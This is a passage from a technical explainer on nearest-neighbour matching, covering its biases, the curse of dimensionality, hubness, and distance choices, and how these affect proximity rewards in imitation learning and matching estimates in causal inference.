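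These errors do not cancel. Value falls on both sides of the best behaviour, so behaviours at −1, −2 and −3 would be overrated by just as much. Neither more demonstrations at 0 nor a different *k* would help. The rates above do not apply here, because they assume that demonstrations become dense everywhere that evaluated behaviour occurs. Viel (2026) allows demonstrations to be sparse in places, but not absent.

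The error changes sign if the system does better than the demonstrations. Suppose the best behaviour is at 2, so that V(*x*) = 10 − (*x* − 2)². The demonstrations at 0 are now worth 6, and matching assigns a value of 6 to each of the three behaviours. Their true values are 9, 10 and 9, so the estimate is 3.33 too low on average. Matching would also have underrated the BeamRider agent, which far outscored its expert.

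A proximity reward uses the distance instead of the matched outcome, so it would rank the behaviours at 1, 2 and 3 correctly in the first version of the example. Average distance can still mislead. Suppose one system has two behaviours at 2, and another has one at 0 and one at 3. The second system is closer to the demonstrations on average, at 1.5 against 2, but its average value is lower, at 5.5 against 6. This is because one large departure reduces value more than two moderate ones here.

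### Correcting the matches

If we know roughly how value changes with the features, we can adjust for the gap between a behaviour and its match. The standard method is to fit a regression, a formula that predicts the outcome from the features, to the recorded cases. Call its prediction F(*x*). Instead of the match's outcome, we then use

outcome of the match + F(*x*) − F(*x*′)

In the doctor's case, a regression on the untreated patients might show that final pressure rises by 1 point for each extra point at the start. He would add 2 to the match's 154 and get 156.

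The regression can be fairly crude because it only has to be right about the difference between two similar cases. Abadie and Imbens (2002) used a straight-line formula in their simulation, and the bias fell to between $40 and $170 for all four values of *k* they tried, from 1 to 64. They also prove that a more flexible regression removes the bias in large samples without adding to the variance. In the real study behind the simulation, a randomised comparison estimated the effect of the training at $1,800 (95% interval $490 to $3,100). Simple matching gave estimates outside that interval with 16 or more matches, while the corrected estimates stayed inside it.

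Another approach, by Holzmann and Meister, fits a separate small regression to each behaviour's neighbours. The bias of this approach can shrink faster than that of simple matching if V is very smooth. Viel and colleagues compared a straight-line version with simple matching on simulated data and found that neither was consistently better. The straight-line version often did best with fewer neighbours than the theory requires.

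Correction can also make an estimate *doubly robust*, which means that the estimate is right if either the regression or the weighting of the demonstrations is right. We can rearrange the corrected estimate into two parts. The first is the regression's average prediction for the evaluated behaviours. The second is its average error on the demonstrations, with each demonstration weighted by how often it serves as a match. If the regression is correct, its errors average out to zero and the first part is the right answer. If the regression is wrong, say because it overrates fast driving, its predictions for fast demonstrations will be too high in the same way. The second part then subtracts the right amount, as long as fast demonstrations carry as much weight as fast driving has in the evaluated behaviour. The match counts supply this weight, since a demonstration serves as a match more often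 where evaluated behaviour is more common.

Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, prove that this works if *k* grows with the amount of data, but more slowly. With a fixed *k*, match counts are very noisy weights, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. *Matching-Based Nonparametric Estimation of Group Average Treatment Effects* (2025) extends double robustness to estimates for separate groups of cases. A developer could use this to estimate a system's average value separately at junctions and on motorways.

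However, the regression has to be fitted to the outcomes of the demonstrations. If every demonstration is worth 10, the best-fitting formula predicts 10 everywhere, even if the demonstrations differ widely in their features. F(*x*) − F(*x*′) is then zero, and the correction changes nothing. Double robustness does not help in the example, because the regression is wrong and no weighting of demonstrations at 0 can make them represent behaviour at 3.

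Adding even a few worse examples can greatly reduce the error. Suppose the developer adds one recorded behaviour at *x* = 2, worth 6. A straight line through the two recorded values falls by 2 for each unit of distance, so the corrected estimates for the behaviours at 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 6 and 4. Their mean is 6, which is only 0.67 too high. The estimate for the behaviour at 3 is still 3 too high, because V falls faster than the line beyond the recorded cases.

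That problem gets worse as the gaps get wider. In the job training simulation, a straight-line regression with no matching underestimated the effect by $2,040, and a regression with squared terms overestimated it by $2,700. A regression could be fitted to demonstrations that differ slightly in value, for instance in how quickly the expert finished, but it would have to extrapolate from good runs to bad ones.

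### Matching averages

If the developer only wants an average, the individual pairs don't have to be close. For example, if the evaluated behaviours are at 1 and 3 and the recorded ones are at 0 and 4, every match is off by 1, but both sets average 2. If V is a straight line, the errors cancel exactly.

For V(*x*) = 10 − *x*² they do not cancel. The average of *x*² is 5 for the evaluated behaviours and 8 for the recorded ones, so their average values are 5 and 2. The developer would have to choose matches that agree on the average of *x*² as well. *Large Sample Properties of Matching for Balance* (Wang and Zubizarreta, 2019) studies methods that do this for a list of such quantities, which grows with the amount of data. The methods search for a set of matches in which the two groups' averages differ by at most a small tolerance on every item in the list. If such a set exists, the resulting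 estimate converges at the usual rate and has the lowest possible variance. It needs no regression for the outcome, but V and the propensity score must be smooth enough for the items in the list to approximate them well.

The method still needs recorded outcomes, and it estimates an average for a system, so it cannot be used to reward individual behaviours. There may also be no set of matches that meets the tolerances. Wang and Zubizarreta prove that such a set is likely to exist in large samples, but only under a stricter overlap condition than matching usually requires. If every demonstration is at 0 and the evaluated behaviours are at 1, 2 and 3, any set of matches averages 0, too far from the evaluated behaviours' average of 2, and the method returns no estimate. Nearest-neighbour matching always returns an estimate, which in this case is 10.

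## Why closeness loses meaning with many features

The number of demonstrations a developer needs grows exponentially with the number of features. If *n* demonstrations are spread evenly over *d* features that each run from 0 to 1, the typical gap between a behaviour and its nearest demonstration is about *n*^(−1/*d*). With 1,000 demonstrations, the gap is about 0.03 for 2 features, 0.50 for 10 and 0.87 for 50. Keeping the gap at 0.1 takes about 10^*d* demonstrations, which is 100 for 2 features, 10 billion for 10 and 10^50 for 50.

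These gaps are the side lengths of a cube, so they are more like a difference per feature than a total distance. The usual *Euclidean* distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature, so every extra feature can only increase it. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports distances for 10,000 random points with 50 features. The median distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour was 1.97, while two random points were 2.87 apart on average. The best match out of 10,000 was more than two-thirds as far away as a point picked at random. With two features, the best match would be only about 1% as far away as a random point.

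### Nearly equal distances

The best match is so far away because distances become more alike as the number of features, *d*, grows, an effect called *distance concentration*. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences on each feature. Over many independent features, large and small differences average out, so nearly every pair of points ends up with a similar total. The total grows in proportion to *d*, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*d*.

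*When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) gives a general condition under which closeness loses meaning as features are added. The condition is that the variance of the distance between a random query and a random data point, divided by the square of its mean, tends to zero, either for the distance itself or for some fixed power of it. Then, for a fixed number of data points, the ratio of the farthest point's distance to the nearest point's tends to 1. Independent features meet the condition, and so do many correlated ones. In a simulation with a million points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only four times as far with 20. The results were almost identical for data in which every feature was correlated with every other.

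*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) points out that people often misread this result. The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1, but under fairly general conditions the difference between them does not tend to 0. With 10,000 random points and 5,000 features between 0 and 1, the nearest point is roughly 28 away and the farthest roughly 30. A proximity reward ranks behaviours by differences in distance, so it could still tell them apart. Whether that ranking is meaningful depends on whether the differences come from the behaviours or from noise in the measurements.

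*The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for the chance that the truly closer of two candidate matches also looks closer when the data contain random errors. Suppose one demonstration is truly identical to the evaluated behaviour, another differs from it by 1 in a single feature, and the recordings of all three contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every feature. The identical demonstration has a 62% chance of looking closer with 100 features, but only a 51% chance with 10,000, because the errors in all the other features obscure the one real difference.

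Now suppose the second demonstration differs from the behaviour by 0.1 in every feature. With 100 features the chance is again 62%, but with 10,000 it is 99.9%, even though the two recorded distances typically differ by only about 3%. The nearest neighbour can therefore be meaningful even when the distances are nearly equal. In general, the choice of neighbour becomes reliable as the number of features *d* grows only if the true difference in squared distance grows faster than √*d*. If the difference grows more slowly, the choice becomes random. Extra features help if enough of them reflect real differences between behaviours, and do harm if they mostly add noise.

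Beyer and colleagues also describe cases in which the nearest neighbour stays meaningful, such as a near-exact match. Another is clustered data, where the demonstrations form tight groups and the behaviour falls inside one of them, as might happen when a robot repeats a well-practised grasp. That group is then clearly closer than the rest, but picking a single nearest member within it is still arbitrary, so it makes more sense to use the whole group. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022), a study of clustering methods, also reports that clustered data are the least prone to concentration. But if the behaviour falls outside every group, as may well happen when a policy reaches a situation no expert met, the choice of the nearest group can be arbitrary too.

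### Hubs

Many features also make some cases nearest neighbours far more often than others. Suppose we list the *k* nearest neighbours of every case in a dataset. Each case appears on *k* lists on average. With few features, most cases appear about that often, but with many features, some appear on a great many lists and others on none. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) calls this *hubness* and the frequently listed cases *hubs*. In its simulation of 10,000 points with normally distributed features and *k* set to 5, no point appeared on more than about a dozen lists when there were 3 features, but some appeared on hundreds when there were 100.

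Hubs arise because some points are a little closer to the centre of the data than others. With many independent features, the lines from the centre to any two points are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the points is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre, so a point slightly closer to the centre is slightly closer to every other point. When all distances are nearly equal, this small difference is enough to make it one of the nearest neighbours of many points. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) describes a more general cause, which is that a point's neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser. More data does not remove the hubs, because the density differences remain.

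Hubs can make a matched average much noisier. If one demonstration is the nearest to 300 of 1,000 evaluated behaviours, its outcome, including any part due to luck, gets 30% of the weight in the average.

A proximity reward can also favour average behaviour over the expert's own. Suppose the demonstrations have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two demonstrations are then typically about 14 apart, but a behaviour that is average in every feature is only about 10 from each of them, so it would tend to outscore a new drive by the expert. With two features and plenty of demonstrations, the expert's new drive would nearly always have a much closer match. Average behaviour can be dangerous. If half the experts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. Salvy and colleagues produced a similar failure in scores used to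 rate image generators by closeness to real images. In a test with artificial data, the "generated" points did not overlap with the "real" ones, but with many features the standard scores for realism were still above zero.

Salvy and colleagues also measured hubness in embeddings of real images and music, using lists of five neighbours. Without hubness, the most frequent 1% of items would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of items would never appear. Hubness was weakest in ImageNet photographs embedded by a network called DINOv2, where the top 1% appeared 4.4 times as often as average and 10% never appeared. It was strongest in pictures of bedrooms embedded by an older network, where the figures were 16.6 times and 31%. Even there, the top 1% filled only about a sixth of the places on the lists, so most comparisons did not depend on a handful of items.

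Language models can produce more extreme hubs. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) compared 50,000 short text excerpts by the Euclidean distance between the vectors that a model computes for them. With the model Pythia and excerpts from a varied collection, 404 excerpts were each among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, and one was among those of 887 others. The hubs mostly had little to do with the meaning of the excerpts they matched. When the paper compared the entries in each model's vocabulary instead, one entry of the model OPT was among the ten nearest neighbours of 49,567 others, nearly the whole vocabulary.

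Some hubs are legitimate. A language model ranks its vocabulary by probability to choose the next word, and a few entries, such as "the" and the comma, repeatedly rank near the top. These hubs are common in text and often correct. On the same collection, Pythia's top-ranked prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. Similarly, a demonstration of ordinary lane-keeping might rightly match much of a system's driving. A developer has to look at the behaviours a hub matches to tell whether the matches are right.

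Comparing embeddings only by direction reduces hubness, but not reliably. *Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2025) found no dramatic hubs this way in large search datasets, but in Salvy and colleagues' embeddings the top 1% still appeared six times as often as average.

A stronger correction lengthens the distances to popular points relative to other distances. Suppose a behaviour is 10 away from a hub and 10.5 away from another demonstration. The hub's own neighbours are 8 away on average, and the other demonstration's are 10 away. Dividing each distance by the square root of that average gives 3.5 for the hub and 3.3 for the other demonstration, so the other demonstration is now nearer. Salvy and colleagues repeated such an adjustment until every point had nearly the same average distance to its neighbours. Across their datasets, the most frequent 1% of items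 had appeared in nearest-neighbour lists 8.8 times as often as average. The adjustment cut this to 1.7 times, and almost every item then appeared in at least one list. Scores for generated ImageNet pictures also correlated better with how often people mistook such pictures for real ones. With one embedding, the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

The correction is riskier for the items under evaluation. To adjust their distances, Salvy and colleagues assume that each item comes from the same distribution as the real data, which is what the score is supposed to test. A bad item can then look much closer than it is. They therefore give no credit to items whose adjustment differs unusually from their neighbours'. A developer who corrected a proximity reward would need a similar safeguard.

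### Intrinsic dimension

The need for 10^*d* demonstrations assumes that behaviour varies independently in every feature, which it rarely does. If we record a car's position 20 times in two seconds, we get 40 numbers, but in a steady turn, the speed and steering angle determine them all. The number of directions in which the data really vary is their *intrinsic dimension*. Beyer and colleagues generated points with up to 100 features that were all combinations of the same two numbers. The contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in ordinary data with one or two features, however many features there were.

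*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real datasets have a low intrinsic dimension, and that nearest-neighbour classifiers still do reasonably well on data with many features. Radovanović and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 real datasets. It was about 55 for a set of film reviews with 11,885 features, and about 10 for a set of medical measurements with 15,154 features. Hubness correlated more strongly with intrinsic dimension (rank correlation 0.80) than with the number of features (0.62). When they shuffled each feature's values among the cases, which preserves the feature's distribution but destroys the connections between features, hubness increased considerably in most of the datasets with many features.

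This makes matching less hopeless than the number of features suggests, but with an intrinsic dimension of 10, it would still take about 10 billion demonstrations to keep the gap at 0.1. The intrinsic dimension also isn't always so far below the number of features. For a collection of newsgroup messages with 7,827 features, the estimate was about 3,200.

We can estimate intrinsic dimension from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In *d* dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 2^*d*. If a behaviour has 10 demonstrations within a distance of 1 and 80 within a distance of 2, the data around it vary in about three directions. Radovanović and colleagues used a refined version of this idea, which finds the dimension that makes the observed distances to the nearest neighbours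 most probable.

Such estimates need plenty of data. Beyer and colleagues tried a method that divides the space into boxes and counts the points in each. It gave 1.6 for an artificial dataset whose true dimension was 2, but it failed on two real datasets because halving each feature's range just once left most points alone in their boxes. A low estimate can also be misleading. With 50 independent yes-or-no features, the possible behaviours are isolated points, so their dimension is zero by this method's definition. But there are about 10^15 of them, and Beyer and colleagues count such data among the worst cases for nearest neighbours.

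### Reducing the features

If behaviour varies in only a few directions, a few features should be enough to describe it. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It keeps only the first few, so noise in the other directions no longer affects the distances. Vandaele and colleagues illustrate this with the activity of 1,770 genes in cells that develop along two branches. When they used all the genes to identify neighbours, they often linked cells on different branches. Reducing the data to two components removed many of these false links.

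Dimensionality reduction cannot recover a signal that is too weak. In Vandaele and colleagues' simulations, common reduction methods began to work well at the same point where nearest neighbours in the full data became reliable. Reduction does not easily remove hubs either, because hubness depends on the intrinsic dimension. Removing redundant features leaves the hubs in place, and reducing the data further loses information.

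Principal component analysis may discard the information that determines value, because it keeps whatever varies most, regardless of outcomes. Suppose expert drivers pass cyclists at many different speeds but always leave a gap of about 1.5 metres. The gap hardly varies in the demonstrations, so the analysis drops it. A system that leaves cyclists only 20 centimetres then looks just like an expert. Experts tend to hold constant what matters most, so choosing features by how much they vary among the demonstrations is especially dangerous.

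*Sufficient dimension reduction* also uses the outcomes. It looks for a few combinations of features that hold all the information the features carry about the outcome. Luo and Zhu (2017), in *Matching Using Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Causal Inference*, match cases on such combinations. They find them with *sliced inverse regression*, which groups recorded cases with similar outcomes into slices and compares the average features of each slice. If the best drives leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space on average and the worst leave 0.4, while the average speed is the same in both, the method keeps the gap and drops the speed.

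Luo and Zhu prove that the bias then depends on the number of combinations. With ten features and two combinations, it is of order 1/*n*, whereas matching on all ten features gives *n*^(−1/5). It is also enough for the demonstrations to cover the evaluated behaviour in those combinations. The proof assumes the right combinations are known, but sliced inverse regression does not always find them. If value is 10 − *x*² and the cases are spread symmetrically around 0, the average *x* is 0 in every slice, so the method drops the only feature that matters. Related methods that compare the spread within each slice can detect it.

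Like the regression correction, these methods need data with different outcomes, so in the cyclist example the developer would first have to record some drives in which the car passed too close to the cyclist.

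## Choosing the distance and the rule for pairing

Changing the units of one feature can change which demonstration is nearest. Suppose that in the run being evaluated, a delivery robot passes a pedestrian at 1.0 metres per second with a clearance of 0.50 metres. In demonstration A, the robot passes at 1.4 metres per second with the same clearance, and in demonstration B, it passes at 1.0 metres per second with a clearance of 0.40 metres. The Euclidean distance from the evaluated run is 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B, so B is nearer. If the developer records clearance in centimetres, the distance to A is still 0.4 but the distance to B is 10, so A is nearer.

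A developer who uses Euclidean distance assumes that one unit of any feature affects value as much as one unit of any other. An extra metre per second of speed then counts as much as a metre of lost clearance if clearance is measured in metres, or a centimetre if it is measured in centimetres, though the developer probably doesn't believe either is right.

### Distances that use only the features

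The usual way to get rid of units is to divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation. If the standard deviation among the demonstrations is 0.4 metres per second for speed and 0.05 metres for clearance, then A is one standard deviation away and B is two, whatever units are used.

The *Mahalanobis distance* does the same and also allows for correlation between features. For two features that differ by *a* and *b* standard deviations and have a correlation of *r*, its square is

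(*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose operators who drive faster also tend to leave more room, with a correlation of 0.8. Demonstration C passes at 1.4 metres per second with a clearance of 0.55 metres, one standard deviation from the evaluated run in both features. It is still closer than A, with a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05 against 1.67, because operators who drive faster usually leave more room, as in C but not in A. Stuart notes that Mahalanobis matching gives the same matches after any linear transformation of the data, including any change of units.

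With this distance, the rarer a difference is, the more it counts. That can be a good assumption when the demonstrations come from experts. In the earlier example of drivers who always leave cyclists about 1.5 metres, principal component analysis dropped the gap because it hardly varied. Mahalanobis distance would instead treat a 20-centimetre gap as very far from the demonstrations. But it would also give heavy weight to changes in anything else the experts happened to hold constant, such as radio volume.

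*Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it ignores the overall size of the numbers. A run at 2.0 metres per second with a clearance of 1.00 metre has a cosine distance of zero from our evaluated run, because both of its numbers are twice as large. This makes sense only if overall size doesn't affect value, which may be true of some embeddings but is plainly false of speed.

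### Difference in value as the distance

The ideal distance between two behaviours would be the difference in their value, |V(*x*) − V(*y*)|. Suppose value falls by 1 for each extra 0.1 metres per second and by 6 for each 0.1 metres of lost clearance. A is then worth 4 less than the evaluated run and B is worth 6 less, so A is the better match whatever the units. Features that do not affect value do not change this distance, and neither do differences between equally good methods, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

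*The prognostic analogue of the propensity score* (Hansen, 2008) introduced the quantity to match on here, the *prognostic score*. It summarises all the information the features contain about a person's outcome without treatment, and in many common models it is the expected outcome. The doctor would look for an untreated patient with the same predicted blood pressure, even if that patient was younger or did not smoke. The matching bias is the average of V(*x*′) − V(*x*), so it is zero when the scores agree exactly. Since the score is a single number, close matches are also easy to find.

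This distance would make a nearly perfect proximity reward. If the demonstration *d* is the best possible behaviour, the negative of the distance is V(*x*) − V(*d*), which is the true value minus a constant. If some behaviour is better than *d*, the reward would fail for that behaviour, since a run worth 2 more than *d* would get the same reward as a run worth 2 less.

But we need V to compute it, and someone who knows V doesn't need matching. Sävje (2021) similarly argues in *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* that if a regression used to correct the matches is good enough to remove the bias, the matching is largely redundant.

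Researchers estimate the prognostic score from untreated people. Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019) warn in *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* that if the same people are used to fit the score and to supply the matches, the score tends to overfit them, which can bias the estimated effect. They therefore set some people aside to fit the score and leave them out of the matching. They also point out that nobody can check with certainty that the score works for the treated group, because nobody has seen those people's outcomes without treatment. Similarly, a developer can't check a score fitted to demonstrations against the evaluated behaviour without measuring its value.

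If the score can be estimated, pairing on it also helps guard against unmeasured factors. Researchers often ask how strongly such a factor would have to influence who gets the treatment before it could explain away their result. Aikens and colleagues point out that its influence would have to be stronger when pairs have similar expected outcomes, because the factor can then bias the comparison less.

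None of this helps a developer whose demonstrations are all worth 10, because the fitted score is the same for every behaviour and so every distance is zero. The developer can still use knowledge of the task to choose features and weights. For small samples, Stuart recommends prioritising features that researchers believe affect the outcome.

### Fitting the distance to reduce error

If the data include rewards, a developer can learn a distance from them without knowing V exactly. Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, do this for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy recorded. Their policies output one exact action in each state, such as a precise force on a joint. The recorded data almost never contain exactly that action, so the method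 uses recorded actions near it and gives closer ones more weight. The weight is proportional to

exp(−distance² / *h*²)

and the method also divides it by how often the recording policy chose such actions. This is a soft form of nearest-neighbour matching. A larger *h* brings in more recorded actions, which lowers the variance but raises the bias, much as a larger *k* does.

As in ordinary matching, the bias comes mainly from the curvature of value, here around the policy's action. Suppose value curves by 8 along one action feature and by 0.5 along the other. With plain Euclidean distance, the bias is proportional to their sum, 8.5. Multiplying squared differences in the first feature by 4 and in the second by ¼ makes the bias proportional to 8/4 + 0.5/0.25, which is 4. (The multipliers must have a product of 1, since *h* sets the overall scale.) If value curved by the same amounts but upwards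 along one feature and downwards along the other, these multipliers would make the two terms cancel.

So the best distance is large in directions where value curves sharply and small in directions where it is nearly straight. Lee and colleagues compute it separately for each state. They take the curvature from their current estimate of value, improve that estimate with the new distance, and repeat. They also prove that when actions have many features, bias makes up nearly all of the error even with the best *h*, so the shape of the distance matters most in that case.

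One test used a task in which a motor swings a pendulum, with an extra action that had no effect. The fitted distance ignored the extra action, and the typical error in the estimated value fell from 0.25 to 0.115. On five simulated robots, the fitted distance reduced the error by 16% to 33%. On six other datasets, each recorded from several unknown policies, it changed the error by less than 10% in either direction.

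### Distance as the ability to get there

None of these distances accounts for whether a learner can get from one state to the other. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) rewarded an agent for a small Euclidean distance to the expert's path in a grid with walls between some cells. The agent got stuck in cells just above the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. Euclidean and cosine distances are also symmetric, while movement often isn't. A car on a motorway can easily reach a point 50 metres ahead, but not one 50 metres behind.

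Chiang and colleagues instead count a state as close to the expert's if the agent could reach an expert state from it in one step. They train a classifier to recognise possible steps, using pairs of successive states from the agent's own experience as positive examples. The negative examples are random pairs of states, and real steps with their two states swapped, on the assumption that most of these are impossible. When the agent enters a state, the classifier scores a step from there to each state in the demonstration, and the agent's reward is the sum of these scores.

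With one demonstration and an added incentive to copy the expert's actions, this reward produced expert-level performance on five simulated robots. An established method that uses Euclidean distance did not reach that level. Without the incentive to copy, the score fell by 38% on a four-legged robot and by 19% on a two-legged runner, but by less than 6% on the other three. The reversed steps made a clear difference only for the most complex robot, a humanoid.

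A learned distance changes during training, which makes rewards from different times hard to compare. On three of the robots, the agent's total reward rose and then fell, but its true performance did not. Chiang and colleagues divided the agent's total by the total that the same classifier would assign to the expert's demonstration at that time. This ratio tracked true performance well enough to help choose among saved versions of the policy.

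This distance assumes that getting back to the expert's path is always a good idea. Chiang and colleagues defend it as the most conservative choice when the agent is somewhere the expert never went and nobody knows the true reward. It still gives no credit to a path that is better than the expert's.

Camera images need a learned distance for another reason. Images of two very different situations may differ by only a few pixels, while a change in the background can alter most of the image without affecting the task. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to embed images so that a simple formula can predict the next embedding from the current one and the robot's action. It also randomly alters the input images during training so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Distances between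 embeddings should then reflect what matters for predicting what happens next, which may not be what matters for value.

Their reward also depends on how far the matched demonstration had progressed. If the robot is within about one step's distance of a demonstrated state, it gets a bonus of α raised to the number of steps left in that demonstration, with α below 1. Otherwise it gets no bonus. For α = 0.9, matching a state 5 steps before success would earn 0.59, and matching one 50 steps before success would earn 0.005. Hovering around the starting position therefore earns almost nothing. The method adds this bonus to a true reward for completing the task, so the robot doesn't rely on resemblance alone.

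### Four ways to pair states

Once we have a distance between states, we still need a rule for which states to compare. Dong and colleagues tested four such rules.

- *Minimum distance* is the rule already described, which uses the nearest expert state from anywhere in the demonstration.
- *Optimal transport* spreads an equal total weight over the states of each run and finds the cheapest way to move the learner's weight onto the expert's. Every expert state has to receive its share, so the learner can't use the same one over and over.
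- *Time-aligned transport* adds the restriction that a state can only be paired with expert states from around the same step. It also compares short sequences of states instead of single ones.
- *Segment matching* divides the demonstration into as many equal segments as the learner's run has steps. It compares the learner's first state with the nearest state in the first segment, its second state with the second segment, and so on.

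Suppose the expert moves along a line through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the average distance that three of the rules assign to four possible runs.

| Learner's positions | Minimum distance | Transport | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (same as the expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (never moves) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (backwards) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 (one step late) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

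Minimum distance doesn't distinguish between any of these runs. Transport detects that the second learner never moves, because three-quarters of its weight has to go to positions it never visited. It can't detect the reversed run, as in the example from Huey and colleagues. Segment matching detects both, but like time-aligned transport, it relies on the learner moving at about the expert's speed.

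### What the rules achieved

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on 32 tasks. In 23 of them, the learner had a fixed set of recorded trajectories and one demonstration. Nine of these tasks involved walking and running, eight a robot hand and six mazes. For the recorded data, they used two learning algorithms, IQL and the stronger ReBRAC. In the other nine tasks, a robot arm had two demonstrations and learned from scratch by exploring. The table gives total scores for the recorded data and average success rates for the robot arm.

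| Reward | Walking and running, IQL | Walking and running, ReBRAC | Mazes, IQL | Robot hand, IQL | Robot arm, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 709 | 796 | 390 | 148 | 21% |
| Minimum distance | 679 | 758 | 404 | 129 | 0% |
| Transport | 662 | 752 | 385 | 137 | 44% |
| Time-aligned transport | 695 | 759 | 383 | 140 | 50% |
| Segment matching | 709 | 759 | 384 | 134 | 49% |

With IQL, some of the proximity rewards did as well as the true reward. Earlier papers had reported similar results, mostly with the same algorithm. ReBRAC made better use of the true reward, and with it all four proximity rewards scored about 5% below the true reward on walking and running tasks. On a smaller set of hand and maze tasks, transport and segment matching scored 482 and 473 with ReBRAC, against 657 for the true reward, although these figures come from only three training runs per task.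 A proximity reward may seem as good as the true one only because the learner can't make use of the difference.

Training with the rewards worked better than only copying the recorded actions on walking and running, where copying scored 454, and on the mazes, where it scored 103. On the robot hand, copying scored 129, the same as minimum distance, but even the true reward did little better there.

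Dong and colleagues used cosine distance for these results and then repeated the IQL tests with Euclidean distance. The total rose in seven of the twelve combinations of rule and task group and fell in five, which doesn't really support their conclusion that performance generally declined. Results on single datasets changed a great deal. Transport rose from 66 to 95 on one hopping dataset, and time-aligned transport fell from 89 to 59 on one running dataset. A developer who tested only one dataset could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which distance is better.

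The formula that turns distance into reward also matters. Dong and colleagues passed every reward through an exponential function before training. For transport they used a steep version, because a gentler one had lowered scores on all the walking and running datasets in earlier work. Both versions rank single states in the same order, but a learner maximises the total reward over a whole run, so the steepness determines whether a few very close states can make up for many distant ones.

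When the robot arm had to explore, the three rules other than minimum distance succeeded between 44% and 50% of the time on average. They also did better than the true reward, which the arm received only when it succeeded, and so hardly ever on most of the tasks. On the two tasks where the true reward worked, it did better than all three rules.

Minimum distance puts no pressure on the learner to reach the later parts of the demonstration, while the other three rules do. In Dong and colleagues' results, this seems to account for most of the difference in performance, and getting the order right adds a smaller amount. Ordinary transport ignores order, as minimum distance does, yet it averaged 44%, compared with 46% for the simplest version of segment matching. Segment matching was ahead on all nine tasks, but by less than 3 percentage points on seven of them. Dong and colleagues draw a slightly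 different conclusion, that a learner which explores needs a reward with time alignment.

Minimum distance probably works with recorded data because the learner has little chance to exploit the flaw. Algorithms of this type keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and few of the recordings show a robot hovering at the start. Dong and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse minimum distance can be than transport. But they measure success by transport distance to the expert, so the bound does not connect either rule to the outcome of the task.

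### When more demonstrations make things worse

Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, using recorded data and IQL. Performance declined with minimum distance and with ordinary transport, but held up with the two time-aligned rules. The decline contrasts with matching in statistics, where more potential matches normally help because the nearest one tends to be closer, which reduces the matching bias.

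This difference arises because a proximity reward uses the distance itself as the estimate. In ordinary matching, a closer match gives a more accurate estimate, which may be higher or lower than the old one, whereas in a proximity reward it can only raise the score. Dong and colleagues scored each run against every demonstration separately and kept the rewards from whichever gave the highest total. An extra demonstration therefore never lowers a run's raw score, and bad runs have the most room to rise.

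Suppose one demonstration passes through positions 0, 4 and 8, and a learner is stuck at position 2. Its minimum distance is 2 at every step. If a second demonstration passes through 2, 6 and 10, the stuck learner's distance falls to 0, the same as for a run that follows either demonstration perfectly. With segment matching, the stuck learner's average distance is 3.3 from the first demonstration and 4 from the second, so the first is still the closer match and adding the second changes nothing. Dong and colleagues similarly explain that, without time alignment, a state can be close to some demonstration at the wrong stage of the task.

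The quality of the demonstrations may also have contributed. The extra ones were the next-best trajectories in each dataset, so they were no better than the first and often worse. Quality can't be the whole explanation, though, because the time-aligned rules used the same demonstrations.

More demonstrations also make transport slow to compute. With 20 of them, calculating the transport rewards for one maze dataset took 48 minutes, more than twice as long as training the policy.

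### Pairing with and without replacement

Statisticians face a similar choice when they match treated patients with untreated ones. Matching *with replacement* lets several treated patients share an untreated match, while matching *without replacement* uses each untreated patient at most once. Sharing gives closer matches, but it leaves more untreated patients unused, and a hub can become the match for a large part of the sample.

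Sävje proves that matching without replacement is generally *inconsistent*, meaning that its estimate does not approach the true effect even with unlimited data. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 are over 80. If 75 of them got the treatment, only 25 are left to serve as matches. Each can be used only once, so the other 50 treated people over 80 have to be matched with someone younger. A sample of a million with the same makeup would have the same proportion of bad matches.

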